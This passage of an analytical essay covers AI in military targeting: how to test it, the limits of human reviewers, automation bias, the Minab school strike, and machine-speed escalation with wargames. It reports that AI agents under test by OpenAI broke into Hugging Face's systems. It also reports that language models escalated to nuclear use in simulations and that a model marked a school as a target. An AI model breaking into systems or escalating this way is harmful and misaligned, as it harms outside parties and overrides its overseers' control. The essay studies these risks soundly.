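The software matches the commander more often, but it also does more than twice as much harm, because it rarely asks. Reporting only the first column would favour the software, which is the wrong choice for most weapons. Referees should also cut the link at random in some runs, since a system that asks sensibly when the link works may act very differently when it gets no answer.

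A second test would plant mistakes in some orders, such as a swapped map reference or a deadline that has already passed, and leave others correct. Testers would count the faulty orders the software queried and the correct ones it delayed, because a system that queries everything is no use under attack.

Rare mistakes take many trials to detect. If a system makes no forbidden choice in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a system at that limit would still make about ten forbidden choices in 1,000 similar cases. The calculation holds only for situations like those in the test. An enemy will look for others, so people whose job is to make the software fail should supply some of the test cases.

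A force would have to repeat the tests whenever it changes the software, the weapons or the standing orders, and keep monitoring the system in use. The patrol drones at the air base went down because two pieces of equipment worked as their makers intended, and the base could have bought either of them after the order had passed its tests. The retesting and monitoring may not happen. GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample of the more than 300 under way, and some were at an early stage.

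## Can people check decisions at this pace?

Tests cannot find every flaw in an order or in the software that carries it out, so armed forces rely on people to catch the remaining mistakes during the fighting. To catch them, an officer needs time, information that does not come from the machine, the skill to judge it, and the power to refuse. An officer who lacks any of these can still press "approve", but anyone else in the same position would have approved the target too.

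Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The hearing opened with an example from 2004 that involved no AI. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A sensor would have correctly detected machine-gun fire. Ellison had very little time, but he could see the man's face and interpret his expression, and his squad had to obey him.

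### What fits into the time available

The average time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by how long each works, divided by the number of targets. Ten reviewers working for 24 hours have 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If the same 1,000 targets arrive in one hour, the reviewers have 36 seconds for each.

The staffing here is illustrative. Keeping ten posts filled day and night would take about 50 people, at the five per post worked out earlier. The naval personnel who redirected simulated missiles did worse when they were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. Keeping reviewers below that level would leave them about 10 minutes per target in the first case and 25 seconds in the second.

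The times in the next table are assumptions too, but they give an idea of what a reviewer could do:

| Check | Time | Mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Read the label and the coordinates | 10 s | A typing error |
| Look at one recent image | 20 s | A building of obviously the wrong kind |
| Find out how old the intelligence is and who supplied it | 1 min | An entry nobody has updated for years |
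| Compare images from several years | 4 min | A change of use, such as a new wall or playground |
| Search public sources for the site | 4 min | A school or clinic with its own website |

The top two checks take 30 seconds and would almost fit into the one-hour rush. All five take nine and a half minutes, which just fits the 24-hour case. But only the slower checks bring in information that may contradict the target file. A reviewer with 36 seconds can confirm that the site on the screen matches the file, which doesn't help if the file is wrong. A doubtful target that takes an hour also uses up the time meant for about three others.

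### Why people miss rare mistakes

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed more submarines the longer they watched. He had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours as it moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. They had enough time, and they only had to notice a plainly visible jump.

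People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did. With better targeting software, mistakes would also be rare. If reviewers missed them at the same rates as the volunteers, 35 mistakes would get through in 1,000 proposals when half were wrong, and 3 when one in 100 was. Better software would still make the process much safer, but less of that safety would come from the reviewer.

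Reliable machines make people less watchful in another way. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues reported on volunteers who flew a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers detected 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. Volunteers whose only task was watching the engines caught most failures either way, so a reviewer probably shouldn't also be answering messages and briefing a commander. Lawrence Freedman, in his foreword to the book by Wright and colleagues, describes a similar effect with satellite navigation. Experienced drivers used to overrule its strange routes, but as it improved people stopped buying road maps, and drivers are now more helpless than before when it fails.

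Someone who only watches a machine decide also understands less about what is going on. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which volunteers chose car routes with different amounts of help from an expert system. After the system failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide for themselves. They had taken in the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. This is a problem for an officer on the loop, who has to step in when the machine has got something wrong.

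### Why people accept wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the largest military experiment on automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, many participants saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers worse at checking. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

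In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, volunteers played the part of a drone operator. They saw a series of images, each marked as enemy or ally and shown for less than a second, and then had to decide whether to fire at one of them. A robot commented on their choice. Its opinions were random, but when it disagreed, volunteers changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The images went by so fast that many volunteers must have been unsure what they had seen, which may be why a second opinion was so persuasive. A reviewer with 36 seconds per target could be in a similar position.

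Machine errors can mislead even trained professionals. In a simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported in 1998, airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The other instruments showed a normal engine, but the pilots shut it down anyway, and many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients described on paper, or 12.5 minutes each. All the doctors saw advice from a language model, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three patients. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, while the doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 85 per cent. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in AI beforehand.

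In the 24-hour case, each of the ten reviewers has 14.4 minutes per target. The doctors had nearly as long for each patient and were experts in what they were judging, so 14.4 minutes may not be enough either if the reviewer starts from the machine's answer. But none of these studies tested officers on real target files. Officers know more about targets than the public does, while also working under orders and more stress.

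People's accuracy also depends on how software presents its results. In 2007 Ericka Rovira and colleagues had 18 people play a targeting game in which software either organised the information or recommended what to do with it. When the software was usually right, its occasional mistakes reduced people's accuracy more if it had made a recommendation than if it had only organised the information. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data. Maven's ranked list of weapons for each target is a recommendation of this kind, though choosing the wrong weapon is usually less serious than choosing the wrong building.

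### Two earlier failures in air defence

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The captain fired about seven minutes later. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but men in the operations room reported that it was descending towards them, and one had identified it as an F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had worked, and blamed the stress of battle and "scenario fulfilment", meaning the crew had fitted what they saw to the attack they expected.

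Seven minutes is far more than the ten seconds that a pilot needs to understand a situation and choose a response. The crew's equipment showed the correct altitude, and they had the authority to hold fire. They went wrong because the captain was directing a gunfight at the same time and his crew's reports did not match the instruments. A machine that checked those reports against the instruments might have saved the airliner.

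In Iraq in 2003, the crew of an American Patriot battery trusted their system too much. On 23 March they shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the Patriot crew could not easily compare their picture with anyone else's. They had about a minute to decide. British investigators noted that the US Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. They added that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft was about to change course.

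Ten days later another Patriot unit killed an American Navy pilot in an F/A-18. The system had falsely reported a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers made ready without meaning to fire, but they were in automatic mode and fired immediately. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied both incidents, counted 11 engagements by American Patriots in that war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. He concluded that Patriot crews, whose training consisted largely of drills, had trusted the automation uncritically and more than it deserved.

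The Patriot crews had a reason to hurry, because a real missile might have killed them within a minute, but an attacker has no such reason when striking most buildings.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews by Yuval Abraham with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 in the first weeks of the war. The main check was whether the person was a man. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing but a stamp of approval.

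The officers said the army had checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people the system marked, it marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives an error rate of 10 to 20 per cent, but the original reporting supports only the lower figure. Confirming that the target was a man would catch very few of these errors, because most of the people wrongly marked would have been men. The officer, with twenty seconds at a screen, had no other way to find out whether the man belonged to Hamas.

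The Israeli army denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine every target independently to make sure it met the army's rules and the law. This contradicts the six officers' account, and outsiders have no records that would settle the matter. The officers agreed on much, but the 20-second figure comes from one of them describing his own work. Records of when officers opened and approved each file would show how common such short reviews were.

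### The school at Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Military Times reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), cites a reported 175. The early figures were hard to verify, and in March a journalist interviewed for Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* pointed out that they all came from the Iranian side.

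The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, which American forces were attacking that day. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by about 2016, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and painted walls. The school also had its own website. But Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the preliminary findings described in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). Bloomberg reported that an American analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019, seven years before the strike, but had recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the discovery did not prevent the attack.

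AI's role in the strike has not been officially established. Unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the old entry went into Maven with other possible targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Klare reports that in March other officials had told the New York Times that the likely cause was human error, not new technology. All of these accounts could be true, since people failed to correct the file and others may then have trusted the software to catch the error. Nothing made public so far shows that an AI model found the school or first labelled it a military site.

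The officials said that the order for an overwhelming first day also left staff less time to finalise targets, and that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the school. Those teams map schools and hospitals near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it, but Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and planners did not involve it. A review would have given the job to someone whose task was to look for civilians, though the Los Angeles Times account leaves open whether that would have raised doubts about the site.

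UN investigators reported in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Their findings are not binding, and no court has tested them. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN council behind the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

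The Pentagon's report might settle how much the software mattered. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. But in October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the midterms at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The report apparently had not come out by early December. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release.

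Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school. Even the owner of a large number of autonomous programs may take much longer to find out what happened. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. At the average American pace in Iran, a force would strike about 3,000 more targets in that time.

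### People also make mistakes without AI

Defenders of targeting software can point to many disasters in which it played no part. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used a poor method to find the address of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have protected embassies still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts and telephoned colleagues, but could not stop the strike. As in the Minab strike, records were out of date and several reviews all relied on them.

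In August 2021 an American drone in Kabul killed ten civilians whom its operators had mistaken for terrorists. Mackiewicz lists this as a case of AI misidentification, but the Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication among the people involved.

Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues that people and machines should check each other for mistakes, Breaking Defense reports. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the congressional hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Software could have compared ten years of pictures of Minab in seconds. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. The function has reportedly caught some anomalies.

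This is a good reply, but it works only if somebody compares both the error rates and the number of strikes. Suppose people working alone get 2 targets in 100 wrong, and people with software get 1 in 100 wrong but strike four times as many. For every 100 targets struck under the old method, the team now strikes 400 and gets four wrong instead of two, so it does twice as much harm despite being more accurate. The extra strikes may still be worth it if they shorten the war or destroy missiles that would have killed people, but the lower error rate alone doesn't show that.

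AI checkers may also share the weaknesses of the AI they check. In November 2026 the testing company Vals gave several models satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025, in which the wall was visible, and asked them to mark military targets, sometimes exactly three. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The test doesn't show that any of these models had a part in the strike, and a model asked instead what had changed since 2013 might have done better. But a second model that sees only the same photograph may easily repeat the first one's mistake.

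### Comparing the remedies

Forces can strengthen weak checks in several ways. The table works out the cost of four of them for the ten reviewers, who have 240 working hours a day between them:

| Remedy | Cost | Does most for | Does least for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine 50 random targets for an hour each | 50 hours, which leaves 12 minutes for each of the others | Faults that affect many targets | A single wrong target |
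| Have two people review every target | Each has 7.2 minutes instead of 14.4 | One person's lapse of attention | An error in data that both rely on |
| Make reviewers wait a minute before approving | Up to 17 hours | Hasty agreement | Missing information |
| Train reviewers on the machine's mistakes | Days of training before a war | Blind trust in the software | Lack of time |

Sampling is the best way to find out how good the software is. If 5 per cent of the targets are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong target, and the commander can then hold the whole batch. If only one target in 1,000 is wrong, the sample has a 5 per cent chance of including it, so sampling would probably have missed the school.

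A force would also have to keep sampling throughout the campaign. In 90 simulated crises reported in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), the average score for expected civilian harm from the strikes that language models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. One model chose nearly four times as many civilian targets as another. These were general-purpose models that have since been replaced, but a force that approved its software after a good first week could be assuming that later weeks will go as well. Feldstein also wants the Pentagon to sample past strikes and check whether its systems had identified the targets correctly.

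Second reviewers help less than you would expect if they worked independently. If two people each miss one mistake in five, and their misses are independent, only one in 25 gets past both. But in a simulator study that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000, pairs were just as likely as people flying alone to follow the automation's wrong advice. Each member of a pair may expect the other to notice. To get the benefit, a force would have to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second and have the two use different sources, such as public records instead of the military database. In the Minab case, a reviewer with a web browser could have been more useful than another with access to Maven.

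A pause works best if it comes before the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a meal-planning task. People relied less on wrong AI advice when the program made them wait for it, ask for it or decide for themselves first, but they also disliked those versions more. In targeting, a reviewer could look at the image and write down what the site is before the software's label appears. A fixed delay is practical in the 24-hour case, but with 1,000 targets in an hour, a one-minute delay for each would take about 17 hours of reviewers' time, and the ten reviewers have only ten hours between them. Commanders would probably switch it off just when reviewers were most rushed. A short delay might have saved the Tornado crew, but a battery that always waited would lose some of its own soldiers to real missiles.

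The evidence on training is mixed. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the machine had failed to mention. The Minab file was this kind of unmentioned problem if staff were waiting for Maven to warn them. Twenty hours of training did not protect the Pakistani doctors. Practice on real failures may help more than lectures. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who also testified in September, wants specialised training for people who work with targeting systems.

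No remedy helps a reviewer who cannot refuse a strike. Commanders can make refusal easier by deciding what happens when time runs out. If a strike goes ahead unless somebody objects, a tired reviewer who does nothing approves it, whereas if it requires approval, doing nothing only delays it. Requiring approval suits nearly all strikes on buildings, but a ship under missile attack needs its defensive fire to go ahead unless somebody objects. Commanders should also check how often each reviewer refuses and what happened to those who did.

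In a one-hour rush, the ten reviewers can't properly check 1,000 targets by any of these methods. Giving each target 14.4 minutes would take 240 reviewers. Otherwise, the commander would have to strike fewer targets or use only those that staff had checked beforehand. Checking beforehand takes far fewer people, but each approval has to expire so that the site is checked again. If a command rechecked a list of 13,000 sites once a year, at 14.4 minutes a site, the work would take 3,120 hours, which two people could do. At an hour a site, it would take about eight people. Yearly rechecks would have given staff around ten chances to notice the wall at Minab.

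## Could fighting at machine speed escalate before leaders can stop it?

When a reviewer misses a wrong target, as at Minab, the force makes one mistake. But if two automated forces face each other, one mistake could start what Scharre calls a "flash war", with each side responding to the other before anyone in either government has heard about the mistake.

### How an exchange could outgrow its orders

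Imagine that countries A and B both patrol a disputed strait with armed drones and uncrewed boats. Each has given its software orders meant for defence. Then one of A's drones develops a navigation fault:

| Time | What happens | The order behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A's drone strays 200 metres over the line that B claims | None |
| 5 s | B's boat points its fire-control radar at the drone | Track any aircraft that crosses the line |
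| 8 s | The drone jams the radar | Jam any radar that could guide a weapon |
| 10 s | B's boat shoots the drone down | Treat jamming inside the line as an attack |
| 25 s | A's other drones sink the boat | Destroy any uncrewed vessel that fires on A's aircraft |
| 40 s | B's shore battery fires a missile at the ship controlling the drones | Strike whoever controls a force that sinks one of B's vessels |
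| 130 s | The missile hits the ship, which has 150 people on board | |

If a reliable report takes ten minutes to reach either capital, both governments will learn of all this at once. A's ministers will hear that B has hit a crewed ship and will have to decide how to respond to an attack that nobody in B's government chose. Apart from the navigation fault, every machine worked properly and stayed within its orders.

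Such an exchange grows or dies out depending on how strongly each side replies. Suppose B's software answers with 1.5 times the force it received and A's with 0.8 times. Each round is then 1.2 times as large as the one before (1.5 × 0.8), even though A always responds with less force than it received. Neither side can tell from its own orders whether the exchange will grow, because it doesn't know the other side's orders.

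If A answered with only 0.5 times the force, each round would be three-quarters the size of the last. An opening attack of 100 units would lead to a total of 400 units against A and 200 against B. At 0.6 times, the totals would be 1,000 and 600. So A suffers less when it replies with less force, provided that B's software is only reacting. If B's government planned the attack, restraint lets B keep attacking while facing less force in return, and in the first minute A may have no way to tell whether the attack was planned.

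The faster the two sides reply to each other, the more rounds take place before leaders can step in. With a reply every 15 seconds, ten minutes allows 40 replies, or 20 rounds. If each reply is smaller than the last, a faster exchange ends sooner, so speed is dangerous mainly when the two sides' orders make the replies grow.

### The market crash of 2010

No publicly known war has begun this way. The best-documented case of automated systems acting faster than people could respond comes from finance, and American regulators reconstructed it almost second by second in a joint report in September 2010.

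At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, as it had been instructed to do.

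At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, but most had recovered much of their loss by about three o'clock.

The five-second trading pause was too short for most people to work out what had happened. It helped by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another and giving buyers time to return. An automatic pause in a battle might also help, even if it were too short for any minister to make a decision, as long as it stopped each side's software from reacting to the other's last move.

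But, as Scharre noted, nobody can halt both sides in a war. Falling prices also create bargains, which gave some traders a reason to push prices back up, whereas nobody profits from calming a growing battle. And the sinking of a ship can't be reversed the way exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the day's strangest trades.

### Wargames with automated forces

The best-known wargame on this question appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It imagined a future in which China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and all of them have automated forces. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the main moves:

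1. An American cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, with little effect.
2. American and Japanese ships exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on fully automatic. China only watches.
3. Following its AI's instructions, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans can't see the point of it, and the blockade fails.
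4. China widens the campaign with submarines and drones, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship is sunk.
5. The allies send forces to hunt the submarines. China shoots down uncrewed aircraft, and the allies then sink a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fires missiles at the allied fleets, which withdraw after taking casualties.

The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the wargame had continued. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that the machines had escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage.

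The list of moves suggests that the escalation came more from misunderstanding than from speed. A machine-designed blockade baffled the Americans, and China may have thought it could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft at low risk because nobody was on board. The allies then decided that China had gone too far and sank the submarine. Sasakawa's account describes no exchange that ran out of control within seconds.

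RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines were exposed to attack, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were exposed. The allies were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. This only works if the other side notices the change and has time to back down.

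This was a single exploratory game, and other players might have stopped after the failed blockade. The systems did not exist, so people had to imagine how they would behave. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Vox correspondent Joshua Keating (2026) describes a later game at Stanford's Hoover Institution, in which an AI-enabled defence drives a crisis over Taiwan out of control. He played a Chinese general alongside political staffers and China specialists. The organisers scripted the crisis, so the game can show how people respond to such an accident but not how likely one is.

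CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more reassuring, suggesting that the balance of AI capability between two rivals is unlikely to change how much escalation risk people perceive. But facing a rival with better AI does not necessarily leave people less time to think, so the finding has little bearing on forces that react within seconds.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also let AI make the decisions in simulated crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several language models in charge of invented countries and found that they tended to escalate. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to a later summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how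 the scenario was framed. Companies have since replaced all of those models.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

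| Share of each model's games in which it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| threatened strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a move that was already extreme. In one of those games, it had chosen several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets.

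Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every game without a deadline but won 75 per cent of those with one. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, a force that tested a model only in crises without deadlines could badly misjudge how it would behave under time pressure.

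The models rarely backed down. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one. After a nuclear threat or strike by one side, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, although the chance of one on any given move was small. Fast exchanges would make accidents more likely by fitting more actions into a crisis. If 1 action in 100 goes wrong, a crisis with ten actions has about a 10 per cent chance of including an accident, and one with 100 actions has about a 63 per cent chance. Software that acts every second would take 100 actions in less than two minutes.

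Critics doubt that these games reveal much about real wars. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that the games provide data on language models, not on the people who would control a nuclear conflict. The models learned from a literature that covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public and discuss their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise finds Payne's scenarios too abstract to show much about real escalation. It favors concrete cases, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, and gives the model doctrine, history and lessons from human games.

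The models in Payne's games played presidents and could choose among 30 national policies, whereas the software in a ship or drone may be able to jam a radar but can't make such choices. Every game ended with a winner, which may have made compromise look like defeat. The models also had as long as they needed to reason, so the games did not test machine speed. The games are more useful as a warning to staffs that ask a language model for advice during a crisis, because the advice could become much more aggressive as a deadline approaches.

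### The false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of why a person should have time to doubt a machine. Scharre's *Army of None* opens with Petrov's night on duty, when Soviet warning satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. The alarm came at a bad moment, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. President Reagan had also announced a missile shield that spring.

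Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even, but a simple calculation suggests they were far lower. Suppose there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of an American attack on any given night, and the new system raised a false alarm one night in 100. Over 10,000 nights, there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so about 1 per cent of alarms would be genuine. Now suppose only one real attack in 100 would start with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance that Petrov's alarm was genuine then falls to about 1 in 5,000.

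Software could do this calculation faster than Petrov, but someone would first have to program in how often its sensors fail and how a sensible enemy would attack. Without that information, software that treated its satellite data as reliable would have reported an attack as certain almost immediately.

Petrov's night is weaker evidence that delay itself helps. Ground radars could confirm an attack only once the missiles came over the horizon, well into their flight of about half an hour. A second, independent sensor could have given him the information he needed in one minute. American officers had made a similar check in 1979, when a training program made it look as though Soviet missiles were on their way. They looked at the raw data from satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. So faster information can give leaders more time, as Horowitz argues, if it comes from a source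 that doesn't share the first one's fault.

Rivals can take that time away again. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* warns that Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons shorten the interval between detecting a launch and having to respond. Petrov had minutes in 1983, but only 15 seconds passed between the sinking of B's boat and the launch of B's missile. An officer with Petrov's judgement could have helped only by questioning the battery's orders the week before.

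### Which limits would hold

A limit on automation is worth more if the other side can check it, and if the government that adopted it would keep to it under attack. The main proposals do unevenly on both:

| Limit | Could a rival check it? | Would a government keep it under attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause before retaliation | Hardly | More likely if close defence keeps firing |
| Zones that automated forces stay out of | Mostly | Until it wants to move forces forward |
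| Time limits on weapons | Only where fuel or batteries set them | It could extend any limit in software |
| Crisis channel | Yes, by calling | Perhaps not |
| Human control of nuclear use | No | Probably |
| UN agreement on autonomous weapons | With difficulty | Unclear, because there is no text yet |
| Suppliers' terms | No | It could change supplier |

#### Pauses

In the strait, A and B would have lost only one drone and one boat if B's shore battery had needed an officer's approval to fire. The boat had already sunk, so the battery's fire protected no one. Pausing before retaliating is therefore much less dangerous than pausing before intercepting a missile, when the delay could lose a ship. A country could also adopt this rule alone, without trusting its rival.

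Waiting is more dangerous if the enemy can destroy the battery during the pause. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first ten minutes will be tempted to remove the pause, while one with hidden or mobile launchers can keep it at less risk. An enemy who learns that the pause lasts ten minutes might also plan an attack that finishes within that time.

RAND recommends that forces assess how likely new systems and ways of fighting are to escalate a conflict. One way to do this would be to test their own orders against many guesses at the enemy's orders, and look for any rule under which the loss of a machine would lead to an attack on people.

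#### Zones and time limits

Leaders can calculate how much time a zone gives them. If armed drones must stay 20 kilometres from the line, one that strays at 50 metres a second needs 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, to reach it. A missile at 850 metres a second covers the same distance in 24 seconds, so zones help much more against drones than against missiles.

Radar and satellites can show whether ships and larger drones are staying out. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. That agreement lasted through the Cold War. The American think tank CNAS (2024) has proposed confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems to prevent dangerous incidents between the United States and China. After running a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution, CNAS urged Washington to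 take the lead on rules that keep drones from colliding. Breaking Defense reported that the participants would give the same advice even if China refused to join.

Zones are hardest to agree on where they are most needed. A and B dispute where the line runs, so a government that accepts a zone around that line may seem to be giving up its claim.

Time limits are harder for a rival to check. It can estimate how long a small drone's battery lasts, but it can't see whether the software's authority to attack ends at 6 a.m. or whether a commander has extended it.

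Governments may impose some limits on themselves anyway. Harvard's Belfer Center expects senior American policymakers to restrict fully autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, for fear of escalation. A blockade would give them days to decide, but a missile attack on the fleet would not.

#### Crisis channels

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the Chinese side treated American worries as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials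 to resume discussing an emergency channel before the May 2026 summit.

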